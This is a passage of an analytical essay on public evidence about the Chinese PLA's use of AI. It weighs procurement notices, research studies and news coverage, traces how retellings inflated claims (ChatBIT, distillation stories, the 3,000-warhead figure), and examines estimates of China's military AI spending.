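The Pentagon's 2020 report doesn't fit a simple theory of motive. It contains two of the phrases that Swaine considers inflated, but it also forecast far too few Chinese warheads, even though a department looking for money had good reason to predict more. Any pressure to exaggerate seems to have affected the report's wording more than its warhead forecast.

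Better evidence would come from agencies that read the same intelligence but reach different figures, each favouring the agency's own budget. The 1960 US forecasts of Soviet missile numbers come close, since the Air Force gave the highest. But even the lowest forecast was far too high, so rivalry between services cannot explain the whole error. Agencies may also disagree because their staff have different training. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could look at questions on which an agency has nothing to gain. If Air Force analysts were also unusually alarmed about a rival's submarines, their habits of thinking would be a more likely cause than the Air Force's budget.

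If an estimate rises just before a budget vote without new intelligence, someone should have to explain why. The best evidence that interests changed the estimate would be a series of drafts in which a figure changed after an office with a stake in it objected, with no new facts to justify the change. Outsiders rarely see such drafts until an inquiry publishes them.

If a department's public estimates were higher than its private ones, that would also suggest it was inflating them to win funding. Peters and Beaver complain of a gap between private and public estimates of China's budget, but they say the public figure is the lower one, whereas a department trying to frighten Congress into spending more would publish a higher one.

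Until such evidence appears, the most useful parts of an interested party's case are often its concessions. Lehane admitted that DeepSeek's model was no better than several American ones, and Swaine admitted that the Pentagon's reports are usually balanced, though neither had an obvious reason to say so unless he thought it was true.

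## What do Chinese documents show about the PLA's use of AI?

The PLA's purchasing notices, research journals and newspapers are the fullest public evidence of what it wants from AI. They show that it is trying many small projects, from submarine detection to licence-plate readers. They are much weaker evidence of what works. Outsiders have found signs of AI in everyday use mainly in warehouses and training. They have found plans, research and purchasing requests for the fast automated targeting that most worries foreign planners.

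### How a notice comes to count as AI

The totals in CSET's two large collections depend on what the researchers counted as AI. McFaul and colleagues first used a list of Chinese keywords to find award notices that might be relevant. They then sorted these notices by checking the titles against a longer list, and separately used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini to check each notice against a written definition. They accepted the result when the two methods matched, and a person decided the other cases. Probasco and colleagues used the same approach to find their 9,000 requests.

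The definition is broad, covering anything that "may involve" developing or using AI, hardware that may run it, and the collection, processing or labelling of data. It excludes only medical systems. The title keywords include "neural network" and "face recognition", but also "data", "server", "drone", "analysis" and "experiment". An order for ordinary servers that got past the first list could therefore pass the title test, and then the model's test because servers can run AI, without anyone checking it. A broad definition helps researchers miss as little as possible, but it means the totals are not reliable counts of AI systems.

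Small sorting errors also matter, because most military purchases have nothing to do with AI. Suppose that 2,000 notices in a hypothetical set of 100,000 concern AI, and that a filter catches 90 percent of those and wrongly admits 1 percent of the rest. It will collect 1,800 notices that concern AI and 980 that don't. More than a third of the collection will be wrong, although the filter classified nearly 99 percent of all notices correctly. McFaul and colleagues checked by hand some of the details that the model extracted, such as prices and winners, but their account of the method gives no error rate for the sorting.

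Totals from different studies are also hard to compare. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* found 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 records from 2020. The later total of 2,857 covers two years and comes from a different search, so the difference between the two totals does not measure growth.

### What the PLA asks for

Some of the RFPs are ambitious. One sought a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another asked for a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Several wanted software to pick out submarines in sonar data. Many others are routine requests from PLA units, including forecasts of fog and tides, number-plate cameras for base gates, translation of English documents, and a tool to check whether phone owners had been gambling.

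Most of the targeting requests were about finding, locating and tracking targets, and a few were about assessing damage after a strike. Software that tracks a ship can help the PLA sink it, but a request for tracking software is not evidence that the PLA wants a machine to decide when to fire.

Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they included doubtful cases. Some requests for space "algorithms" may involve only the ordinary mathematics of orbits. Requests for help maintaining computer networks seldom mentioned AI, but usually involved collecting and analysing a lot of data. When a request for ocean data could have served either research or war, the team assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA had issued it. That assumption is reasonable for any single notice, but some of these requests may have been for routine peacetime needs such as weather forecasting.

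Translation adds another uncertainty. The Chinese word *mubiao* can mean a target or simply an object. McFaul and colleagues translate one phrase containing the word as "object detection", the usual name for software that finds things in pictures. Probasco and colleagues translate the same phrase as "target detection", though they warn that it may mean "object detection" in the space requests. They also used mentions of a "target" to help separate targeting requests from surveillance requests, so they may have counted some requests for ordinary image software as targeting requests.

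They also did not count the requests by task, since many were vague or covered several tasks at once. The PLA repeatedly asked for help in finding ships and submarines, but readers can't tell whether such requests made up 5 percent of the total or 50. The collection is therefore good evidence of the range of the PLA's interests but poor evidence of its priorities.

Some of the documents are notices in which a unit only announces that it intends to buy something, before it issues a request. Probasco and colleagues think the small budgets may mean that the PLA expects little from each project. The short deadlines should help the PLA find out quickly what works, but many requests exclude companies that have operated for less than three years, including some of the firms most likely to have new ideas.

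More recent notices name models and chips. CSET describes an August 2025 request for a system that would use a DeepSeek model to translate documents, answer questions, compare images and analyse flight paths. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to American export controls, for modelling work with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Sixteen chips would fill about two standard servers, so this was a research purchase. However, CSET has found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware made between 2023 and 2026.

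CSET concludes that the PLA "is deploying" Chinese commercial models for military purposes. The purchasing notices it cites are requests, so they support only the weaker claim that the PLA wants to deploy these models. CSET acknowledges in the same article that such notices are not enough to make comprehensive claims about adoption or to determine how many American chips the PLA uses.

### What the contracts add

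The 2,090 award notices that gave a value averaged about $256,000, enough for a prototype or some equipment but not for a major weapon. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 competing bidders, of which 1,560 won at least one award.

The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 percent (the study's text gives 16). The total value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent. This is better evidence of growth than a comparison between studies, because the method stayed the same, but it covers only two years. Some of the increase could also come from units publishing more of their purchases, or from suppliers and buyers adding fashionable AI terms to titles.

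DeepSeek's models became popular in early 2025, and the PLA began asking for them within months. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) found dozens of procurement notices naming DeepSeek over about six months, on a PLA website that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi firm that builds its machines mainly on Huawei chips. The foundation infers that traditional suppliers could not meet the demand, which may be right, but private firms could also have won by charging less. The foundation calls the PLA's adoption of DeepSeek "nascent", although some trials are under way.

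### Journals and newspapers

Research papers usually reflect an earlier stage of development than purchases do. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 for the RAND Corporation paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. They used 16 journals that the PLA publishes or its researchers often write for, along with speeches and news reports.

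The main subject was the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Researchers wrote about spotting small objects from drones, recognising ships, planning missiles' paths and dividing tasks among drones in a swarm. They wrote far less about logistics. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of the PLA's priorities, but it partly reflects their choice of journals, which included *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Communication Countermeasures* but no logistics journals. They argue that the journals are representative because the research matches the PLA's stated aim of speeding up its kill chains, but weapons journals would publish weapons research whatever the PLA's priorities were.

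They also acknowledge that the articles may not reflect what PLA units do, that they could read only the abstracts of some, and that all were too recent for citations to show which ones mattered. They leave open how often ideas from these journals reach fighting units. Until someone measures that, an analyst cannot infer from a hundred papers on drone swarms when the PLA will have a working one.

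Newspaper essays by officers show stated aims, an even earlier stage. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) examined about 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, published in 2023. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, found that 132 of them discussed military AI. The most common application was decision-making, with 40 articles, followed by uncrewed weapons, with 27.

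Some of these writers expect AI to advise commanders first, then draft whole operational plans, and finally run a battle from planning to combat. They note that AI had beaten 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam and suggest that it may well surpass most commanders too. The argument is weak because an exam has settled answers and no enemy is trying to mislead the candidate. Other articles in the same newspaper raise similar objections, warning that battlefield data arrive unlabelled, that opponents use camouflage and deception, and that methods that work on civilian data may fail in war.

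The *PLA Daily* contains both alarming and reassuring quotations about AI. Takagi's count is more useful than any single quotation because it covers every theory article from a whole year. It shows that PLA thinkers are very interested in AI and know about its dangers, but not that their commanders have approved or paid for what they describe.

### What Chinese authors say is holding the PLA back

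*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) is the fullest survey of Chinese complaints, though it is now a few years old. It covers 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The rest were by writers who had other affiliations or gave none.

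Many of their complaints were about data. Authors from a naval academy wrote that the PLA recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised the records. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and several authors doubted that exercises could supply realistic data for training AI weapons. Others said that Chinese sensors were worse than the best foreign ones, that enemies could jam the links to drones, and that underwater vehicles could hardly communicate over long distances. They also complained that the PLA lacked common technical standards and could not test autonomous weapons in every situation they might meet.

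Most of the authors believed the United States was ahead in military AI, and several cited American tests that the press had reported. They may have mistaken a rival's announcements for evidence of what it can already do, as American analysts risk doing with China.

Chinese authors may exaggerate weaknesses for their own reasons. The vice chairman of a sensor industry association described the poor quality of Chinese sensors and called for an industrial policy to fund the companies that make their components. The complaint may be true, but the author's industry stood to gain from it. Authors also face pressure to keep quiet, since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career and censors can remove an article. Bresnick allowed for this by treating some recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. This is sensible but could go too far, because researchers in a strong army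 also recommend improvements. Authors outside the PLA may not know what capabilities it has.

Later studies found many of the same problems. Wang and colleagues report that in 2024 and 2025 PLA authors still lacked real-world data, especially about underwater conditions and air combat. These authors proposed collecting more data, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that need less of it. PLA researchers were also still studying communication between drones, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the PLA has not solved the problem. The inference is plausible but weak, since engineers keep working on problems they have partly solved.

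In the purchasing notices, Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests to record ocean noise, map underwater salt levels and buy storage for the results. These requests are better evidence of a data shortage than an author's complaint, because a unit that spends money on collecting data probably does lack it.

In the newer articles, PLA authors also worried that officers did not understand AI well enough. They feared that AI would invent facts, or trap its users in "information cocoons" where they saw only what the system selected. These concerns may not be new. Bresnick's study left out workforce questions, and chatbots came into wide use only at the end of the period it covered.

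Military researchers disagree about DeepSeek as well. One article that Jamestown Foundation cites claims that DeepSeek is about an eighth of GPT-4's size and can therefore run on drones. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so the claim rested on a guess. Researchers at a PLA artillery academy thought DeepSeek's R1 was far too large for small autonomous vehicles. Other evaluations reported that targets were assigned too aggressively, that response times varied and that the tests were too small to support firm conclusions.

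The studies also differ on how much the PLA worries that AI could start or escalate a war. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of this risk and suggest it may be a blind spot. Most of the writers Bresnick cites feared that AI could make war more likely or harder to control, and Takagi found warnings about unintended first strikes in the *PLA Daily*. The search methods probably explain much of the difference. Bresnick searched for AI alongside terms such as "strategic stability" and "nuclear weapons", while Wang and colleagues relied heavily on engineering journals. An analyst who read only the engineering papers could easily conclude that the PLA was more reckless than it is.

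### What the documents miss

Broad keywords, hopeful requests and promotional articles make the PLA's AI look more advanced than the evidence warrants. Secrecy makes it look less advanced, and this effect may be strongest when a project succeeds. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that performs well on a public contract can gain access to contracts that the PLA offers privately. If a prototype works and the PLA orders more of it in secret, no further public records appear. The same happens if the prototype fails and the PLA drops it, so outsiders cannot tell from the lack of records whether a project succeeded.

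The PLA can also adopt an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's without publishing a purchasing notice. In a 2025 interview with Chinese media, a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, which belongs to a state-owned aircraft maker, said the team was already using DeepSeek in its research. Counts of purchasing notices will therefore miss some use of AI, and will probably miss more as free models improve.

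Because some RFPs have been deleted, a researcher who tried to repeat the work of Probasco and colleagues today would find fewer of them and, without the older copies, might think that the PLA had lost interest.

The PLA is more open about some projects than others, however. Probasco and colleagues were surprised by how openly it asked for deepfake systems and for ways to track satellites. They think it published such detail to attract commercial suppliers it had not worked with before. If so, the public record should be more complete for work that needs civilian help than for work the PLA's traditional suppliers can do in private. Those suppliers can probably develop missiles and their guidance software in private, which may be one reason the collection covers no major weapons.

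### AI that the PLA has fielded or tested

The clearest evidence that the PLA uses AI comes from logistics. Army, navy and air force units in several provinces have said in official media that they use AI to manage warehouses, and Wang and colleagues also found numerous reports of AI in education and simulated training. Official media have an interest in showing progress, but they would gain little by inventing reports about warehouse software, and similar reports came from several regions. These reports are weaker evidence of how well the systems work. Researchers at the PLA's logistics university wrote in 2025 that unreliable algorithms were among the obstacles to using AI to optimise supply on the battlefield.

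The most visible evidence came from the September 2025 military parade in Beijing, which featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and aircraft designed to fly with piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The parade did not show how well these vehicles can operate without a person in control. Chinese state media advertised the parade's high degree of intelligentization, but one of the three examples in the *People's Daily* was the use of simulation to rehearse the parade.

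The table lists the main public evidence of systems that have moved beyond the request stage, and one row covers the ambition that foreign planners fear most.

| System or use | Public evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse management | Reports from units of three services | Fairly good evidence of use in some units, little on results |
| Education and simulated training | Many official articles | Fairly good evidence of use, little on whether troops learn more |
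| Uncrewed vehicles in the 2025 parade | Public display | Strong evidence that the hardware exists, weak evidence of autonomy |
| GJ-11 drone flying with a J-20 fighter | Chinese footage | Good evidence of a joint flight, weak evidence that AI controlled it |
| One operator directing more than 200 drones | State television report on a military university, January 2026 | Moderate evidence of a trial, none of use by combat units |
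| Automated kill chains and teams of cooperating AI systems | Essays and research papers | Evidence of aims and research only |

In the most impressive item, the report about the 200 drones, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology said the drones could fly in formation and divide up tasks such as watching several targets. But a test run by the system's designers is very different from a battle in which the enemy jams the radio links and shoots back. Wang and colleagues note that most drones in the war in Ukraine still have human pilots and do not work together, even though both sides have strong reasons to automate them. They conclude that swarming is under active development and not yet mature.

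Organisational changes are harder to interpret. In April 2024 the PLA created an Information Support Force to run its networks, and in June 2025 it gave the force a university whose subjects include big data and "intelligent vision". Most military AI needs networks and trained officers, so these changes suggest a serious commitment, but they do not by themselves give the PLA a working AI system.

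Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of automated kill chains and cooperating AI systems, with no concrete application or published result. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a real system would be to leave public traces. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent estimate that the PLA has fielded a particular system. Finding no traces should lower that estimate to about 9 percent if a fielded system would leave them nine times out of ten, but only to about 44 percent if it would leave them one time in five.

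Warehouse software is probably close to the first case, because units like to publicise it. Automated targeting is probably closer to the second, because the PLA has good reason to hide what such a system can do and where it fails. The lack of public evidence for automated targeting should therefore lower an estimate a little, and secrecy alone is not a reason to raise it.

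## How do reports turn plans into capabilities?

Most people who worry about the PLA's AI read news stories about its purchasing notices and research papers rather than the documents themselves, and a claim can grow with each retelling. Suppose one PLA unit asks suppliers for software that finds ships in satellite images. A think tank writes that the PLA "is adopting" such software, a newspaper writes that China's military "uses" it, and a senator warns that China can find any American ship within minutes. Nobody has lied, and each may have changed only a few words, but the claim has grown from a request to skilled use, and from one unit to the whole PLA.

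Retelling can also make one source look like several, a problem that intelligence analysts call circular reporting. An analyst who has the think tank's paper, the newspaper and the senator's speech may count them as three sources that agree, although all three depend on the same notice. To avoid this, the analyst can trace the claim back to the first document and compare the wording at each step.

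### From seeking servers to "actively using" AI

On 20 November 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of the Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, published a report on Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report is mostly about American companies that use these models. None of its five main findings is about the PLA's use of them, but the chairmen also cited PLA purchasing records, and some of the coverage focused on those.

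*China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency IANS published on Prokerala, describes the records carefully. A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment where personnel practise on computer systems, and called for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In January the PLA had sought servers for a command system that would support development work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Another notice asked for help with medical records. IANS noted that the July notice described what the military wanted to buy, and that the committees had not identified a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

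A different version appeared online the same day under the headline *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). According to its first sentence, China's military "is actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen for sophisticated cyber training exercises. The second cites records in which the military "sought servers" able to run these models. According to a disclaimer, AI had "refined" an agency story for readability, and no human editor had reviewed the result. The disclaimer doesn't name the agency, but the details closely match those from IANS.

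The claim that the PLA uses these models in cyber drills is unproven but may well be true. The PLA had awarded contracts for DeepSeek systems by 2025, and its researchers had tested some, so it is very likely using DeepSeek for something. But a request for a cyber range does not show that a supplier has delivered one, or that anyone has trained on it. Specialists also make this inference, as CSET did when it cited requests as evidence that the PLA was deploying commercial models.

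The July notice may not be new evidence. CSET described a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui Province that sought a cyber range that had to work with DeepSeek and used the same two phrases about attack and penetration. The PLA could have advertised one project twice, or a second unit could have copied a standard specification, and an analyst couldn't tell which by counting notices. If it was one project, the PLA was still looking for a supplier sixteen months later, which would suggest that the first attempt had failed or stalled. Two projects would suggest that interest was spreading.

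### GPT-3.5 and Unit 96941

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers were training their own AI on the output of American models. In this technique, called distillation, developers use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which they can run on their own machines. The Reuters story, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), is based on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents.

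One example is *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. It is about software that describes a piece of computer code in a sentence. According to the abstract, ChatGPT can do this, but programmers who use it have to send their code to a third party, which many organisations will not accept. The researchers therefore used sample output from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model released in 2022, to train a small open-source model that they could run themselves, and reported that it did the job about as well. The abstract does not mention military code.

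The abstract also follows, almost sentence by sentence, that of *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), a paper by two computer scientists at the University of Notre Dame. Su and McMillan collected 2.15 million GPT-3.5 descriptions of code from open-source Java programs and trained a model on them with 350 million parameters, the same size as the PLA unit's. They then released the GPT-3.5 output publicly, so the PLA researchers may have reused it without sending anything to OpenAI.

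The claim reached most readers through a think-tank study and a news agency. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed the paper for the Jamestown Foundation, which gave Reuters its research before publication. AsiaOne reprinted the Reuters story as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), and the technology site SiliconANGLE retold it in *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026).

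| Account | Who did it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues, abstract | Six authors at Unit 96941 | Trained a small open-source model to summarise code, using sample GPT-3.5 output |
| Cheung | A unit that "may be part of the PLA Rocket Force" | Distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise code almost as well |
| Reuters, reprinted by AsiaOne | "A military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit" | Used GPT-3.5 to process "sensitive military source code", then trained a domestic model to run inside military networks |
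| SiliconANGLE | "The main cyberwarfare group" in the PLA | Developed a model that specialises in safely processing sensitive data on military networks |

There is good evidence that researchers in a PLA unit trained a model on GPT-3.5's output, but no proof that the PLA runs that model on its networks or that the researchers put sensitive military code through GPT-3.5. The claim about military code is also odd, because the method was meant to avoid showing such code to an outside company. SiliconANGLE's description of the unit is probably false. The PLA has a separate Cyberspace Force, and Cheung tentatively places the unit in the Rocket Force because that service uses unit numbers beginning with 96.

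A second story grew in a similar way as it was retold. Reuters described a 2024 paper in which researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones. Reuters did not say who had made the original model, but SiliconANGLE called it "U.S.-made", which is also unproven.

Reports can also exaggerate reassuring claims. Trevor Koverko, who co-founded an AI data company, told Reuters that distilled models remain less capable than the models they learn from, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). SiliconANGLE turned this into a forecast that worries about China using distillation to surpass the United States were probably unfounded. Koverko's quoted words don't imply that, because a country can copy some capabilities and invent others.

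A claim can even change within one document. In a summary of the findings, Cheung writes that distilled models "are either already being used, or are proposed to be used" for surveillance and military purposes. In the introduction, Cheung leaves out the proposed uses and writes that Chinese models built partly by distillation "are being used" in military applications. Most of the military papers Cheung then describes are experiments or surveys. For instance, researchers at the North University of China distilled Anthropic's Claude into a text classifier that they proposed for monitoring social media.

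That example is hard to check because its footnote leads to a paper about attacks on image-reading models in command systems. Two other footnotes also seem to cite the wrong papers, and the three titles would match the three claims in a different order, so somebody probably mixed them up. The claims may still be true, but the error suggests that few of the people repeating them have looked up the papers.

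Cheung also gives a good reason to think the papers understate China's progress. Chinese journals take a year or two to publish research, so the experiments used American models from 2023 and 2024, and more recent work is probably better. But a delay in publishing research is weak evidence about whether the PLA has put any of these models into service.

### One story, many headlines

The Jamestown study and the Reuters story share most of their evidence, although they look like two investigations that reached the same conclusion. Cheung analysed more than 60 of the 80-odd papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more examples, so its story adds some evidence of its own. Its reporters could confirm that the papers exist and what they claim, but not that the systems work.

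The headline changed as other outlets repeated the story. Reuters reported in its headline that "Chinese military researchers" had used American models. One rewrite dropped the word "researchers", which made the Chinese military itself the user. The third version, the OECD's *China Uses US AI Models to Enhance Military Capabilities* (2026), is an entry in a database of AI incidents. Its title names the whole country as the user and implies that the models made it stronger. AI generated the entry from press coverage, and a notice warns that it does not represent the OECD's official views. But a busy reader could easily miss the notice and give the claim more weight because the OECD's name is on it.

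Counting copies as separate reports can make a doubtful claim look nearly certain. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a PLA unit is using a certain system. Suppose that a news report of such use is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report should raise the estimate to about 43 percent. Five independent reports should raise it to about 98 percent, because the factor of three applies five times. If four of the reports copied the first, the estimate should stay at about 43 percent.

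### ChatBIT

Similar changes occurred in 2024, when Reuters reported on a Chinese chatbot called ChatBIT. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built it from LLaMA-13B, an early open-weight model from the American company Meta. Two of the six authors worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to adapt the model to answer questions about open-source military intelligence.

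ChatBIT's developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of LLaMA, using four standard scores that measure how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher, and the developers concluded that it gave more accurate and reliable information. The original paper had thus exaggerated its results before any journalist read it, because a wrong answer can still score well on these measures. For example, an answer that a ship sailed on Tuesday shares nearly all its words with a reference answer that it sailed on Thursday.

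Reuters was fairly careful. The version of its report that Dawn published as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) said the tool was for "potential military applications". Other coverage soon dropped the word "potential". GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* described a model "for military use", and the headline of The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* attributed the work to the military instead of the researchers, although the article itself was accurate on this point. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, says ChatBIT "is designed to support military operations". That is defensible, since intelligence supports operations, but it suggests something much closer to a fielded system than to a question-answering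 experiment. Zhang and colleagues do not mention deployment in their abstract, so the claim that the PLA uses ChatBIT is unproven.

A small mistake helps show who copied whom. The paper's abstract names LLaMA-13B, but the Ghanaian Times' copy of the Reuters story, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, calls the model "Llama 2 13B", the next generation. GZERO Media and RSIS make the same mistake. Scholars use shared errors to trace how old manuscripts were copied, because two scribes rarely make the same unusual mistake independently. GZERO Media credited Reuters openly, and the RSIS commentary probably depends on the same story, directly or at second hand. The absence of the mistake is much weaker evidence that a report is independent, since The Decoder named the model correctly and was also retelling Reuters.

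### Three thousand warheads

The best-known recent case of circular sourcing about the PLA concerns nuclear weapons. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official who taught at Georgetown University, completed a three-year study of the tunnels in which China hides its missiles. He suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most outside estimates ranged from 80 to 400. The Washington Post reported that his students had used satellite images, military journals, blogs and even a fictionalised television drama about Chinese artillery soldiers. Before the study was published, senior Pentagon officials were reading it and it had led to a congressional hearing.

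Gregory Kulacki, a China specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traced the Chinese sources for the warhead figure to a 1995 internet posting that Chinese websites had been copying ever since. The copies made one unsupported guess look like a widely known fact in China.

Karber's figure was almost certainly false. Hui Zhang, a physicist at Harvard, estimated in 2011 that China had about 1.8 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. At four kilograms per warhead, that is enough for 450 warheads, while 3,000 would have needed about 12 tonnes. In 2012 General Robert Kehler, who commanded American nuclear forces, said he did not believe that China had hundreds or thousands more warheads than US intelligence had reported. The Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was still in the low 200s.

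Karber had suggested that China might have 3,000 nuclear warheads. The tunnels were real, and Chinese media had reported in 2009 that the network was about 5,000 kilometres long. But its length is evidence of how much China wants to protect its missiles and poor evidence of how many it has, because a country with few missiles has more reason to hide them well.

### Missile silos in the desert

Outsiders using public evidence are sometimes right before governments say anything. In December 2010, Chinese aviation enthusiasts posted photographs of the J-20 stealth fighter on a runway, a couple of weeks before its first flight. American officials were still saying publicly that they expected such aircraft much later.

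The most important case came in June 2021. Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, at the Middlebury Institute in California, announced that commercial satellite images showed 119 nearly identical building sites in the desert near Yumen, in western China. They thought these were silos for long-range missiles. The sites lay about three kilometres apart in a grid, and many had dome-shaped covers like those China had used while building silos at a known missile training ground. Some Chinese commentators suggested that the sites were a wind farm.

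In July Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, found a second field near Hami, about 380 kilometres away. In August Roderick Lee, at a US Air Force research institute, identified a third in Inner Mongolia. Unlike the copies of the Reuters story, these findings supported one another, because each team had found different sites and other analysts could examine the images. US Strategic Command responded that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along". The Pentagon later confirmed that China had built at least 300 silos in the three fields.

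After the discovery, some also made the stronger claim that China was about to deploy a missile in every silo. Lewis warned at the time that China might instead move fewer missiles around so that an enemy would not know which silos to attack. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100 missiles, about a third of the number needed to fill the silo fields. The silos were real, but the claim that each would get a missile was still unproven more than four years after the discovery.

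## How much does China spend on military AI?

The PLA does not publish an AI budget, and nobody outside China has a reliable figure. Two CSET studies, from 2019 and 2021, suggested that the PLA was spending a few billion dollars a year or less. Both are now out of date, though people still quote them. Much larger numbers have also circulated, usually because someone mistook one kind of spending for another.

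### Where the $70 billion came from

In July 2018, General VeraLinn Jamieson of the US Air Force told an audience that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. That implies growth of about 80 percent a year. Jamieson did not publish a method and spoke of "total spending" in China, which could include everything private companies bought.

A year later, an opinion article in The Hill compared the $70 billion, a figure for the whole country, with the $4 billion that the Pentagon alone reportedly planned to spend on AI research. In December 2019 MIT Technology Review described the $70 billion as a projection of what the Chinese *government* would spend. That month The Next Web's *Why China's 'military AI budget' is irrelevant* (2019) referred to a belief that China was spending tens of billions a year on *military* AI. Both articles were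 about a study that had found such numbers far too high, so the claim was still changing while journalists were reporting its refutation.

### A ceiling from undisclosed money

The study was by Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*. They began with the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which reported 832.7 billion yuan ($120.7 billion) of spending on science and technology. The ministry assigned 523.9 billion yuan of this to named purposes and left 308.8 billion unexplained. Acharya and Arnold used the unexplained money to estimate military research on AI in three steps:

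1. They supposed that all 308.8 billion yuan (about $45 billion) was military, though they thought this highly unlikely.
2. They assumed that about 60 percent of it, or 185 billion yuan, went on research and development. The percentage came from an earlier study of China's 2011 budget.
3. They assumed that between 1 and 10 percent of the research money went on AI. This gives 1.8 to 19 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million to $2.7 billion.

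The tenfold range comes entirely from the third step, which uses percentages from civilian research. About 3 percent of the money that China's main science foundation awarded in 2018 went to projects with AI terms in their titles or summaries. For applied research, Acharya and Arnold read government funding calls that described 594 projects. Of these, 22 were about AI under a strict definition and 85 under a broad one that included robots and "smart" infrastructure. Those projects accounted for 3 and 13 percent of the funding, respectively. Acharya and Arnold rounded the higher figure down to 10 percent because much of that money probably paid for hardware.

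They had no evidence that the PLA favoured AI more or less than civilian agencies did. If the PLA had spent 20 percent of its research money on AI, the ceiling would have doubled to about $5.4 billion. The second step matters much less, since even treating all the undisclosed money as research would raise the ceiling only to about $4.5 billion. Spending could also have been below the low figure of $300 million, which rests on the unlikely assumption that all the undisclosed money was military. If only half was, the low figure falls to about $150 million.

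Acharya and Arnold gave these numbers "very low certainty", but they are enough to rule out the largest claims about Chinese government spending. Even if the PLA had spent all $45 billion of the undisclosed money on AI, it would have spent well under $70 billion. The study does not refute Jamieson's literal statement, because it did not measure what private companies spent.

Some claims that China was outspending America relied on guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds. Acharya and Arnold listed 48 that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. But Chinese guidance funds had raised at most a third of what they announced, and Shanghai's AI fund began work in 2019 with only a tenth of its $15 billion target. A third of $628 billion is about $209 billion. If the funds invested a fifth of that in a year, an unusually fast rate, they would invest about $40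 billion. If 5 to 20 percent of that went to AI, the funds put between $2 billion and $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018.

*China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026) cites a newer estimate from Stanford University that Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages just under $8 billion a year, though investment in the later years was probably well above the average. Neither figure measures military spending, and the companies may spend little of the money on research.

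### From 343 contracts to $1.6 billion

CSET's second study, *Harnessed Lightning*, looked at purchases instead of research. Its researchers took 18,354 public equipment contracts from April to November 2020 and searched the titles for words such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm". They found 523 contracts, then removed 180 that had little to do with AI, such as orders for ordinary automated machinery. The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the 18,354 contracts. They included an "intelligent" alarm for $1,300 and a $3 million system for managing drone data.

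The researchers then estimated how much the PLA spent on equipment. In 2017, the last year with detailed figures, equipment made up 41 percent of the official defence budget. Applying that share to the 2021 budget of $209 billion gave $86 billion, and 1.9 percent of that is about $1.6 billion a year.

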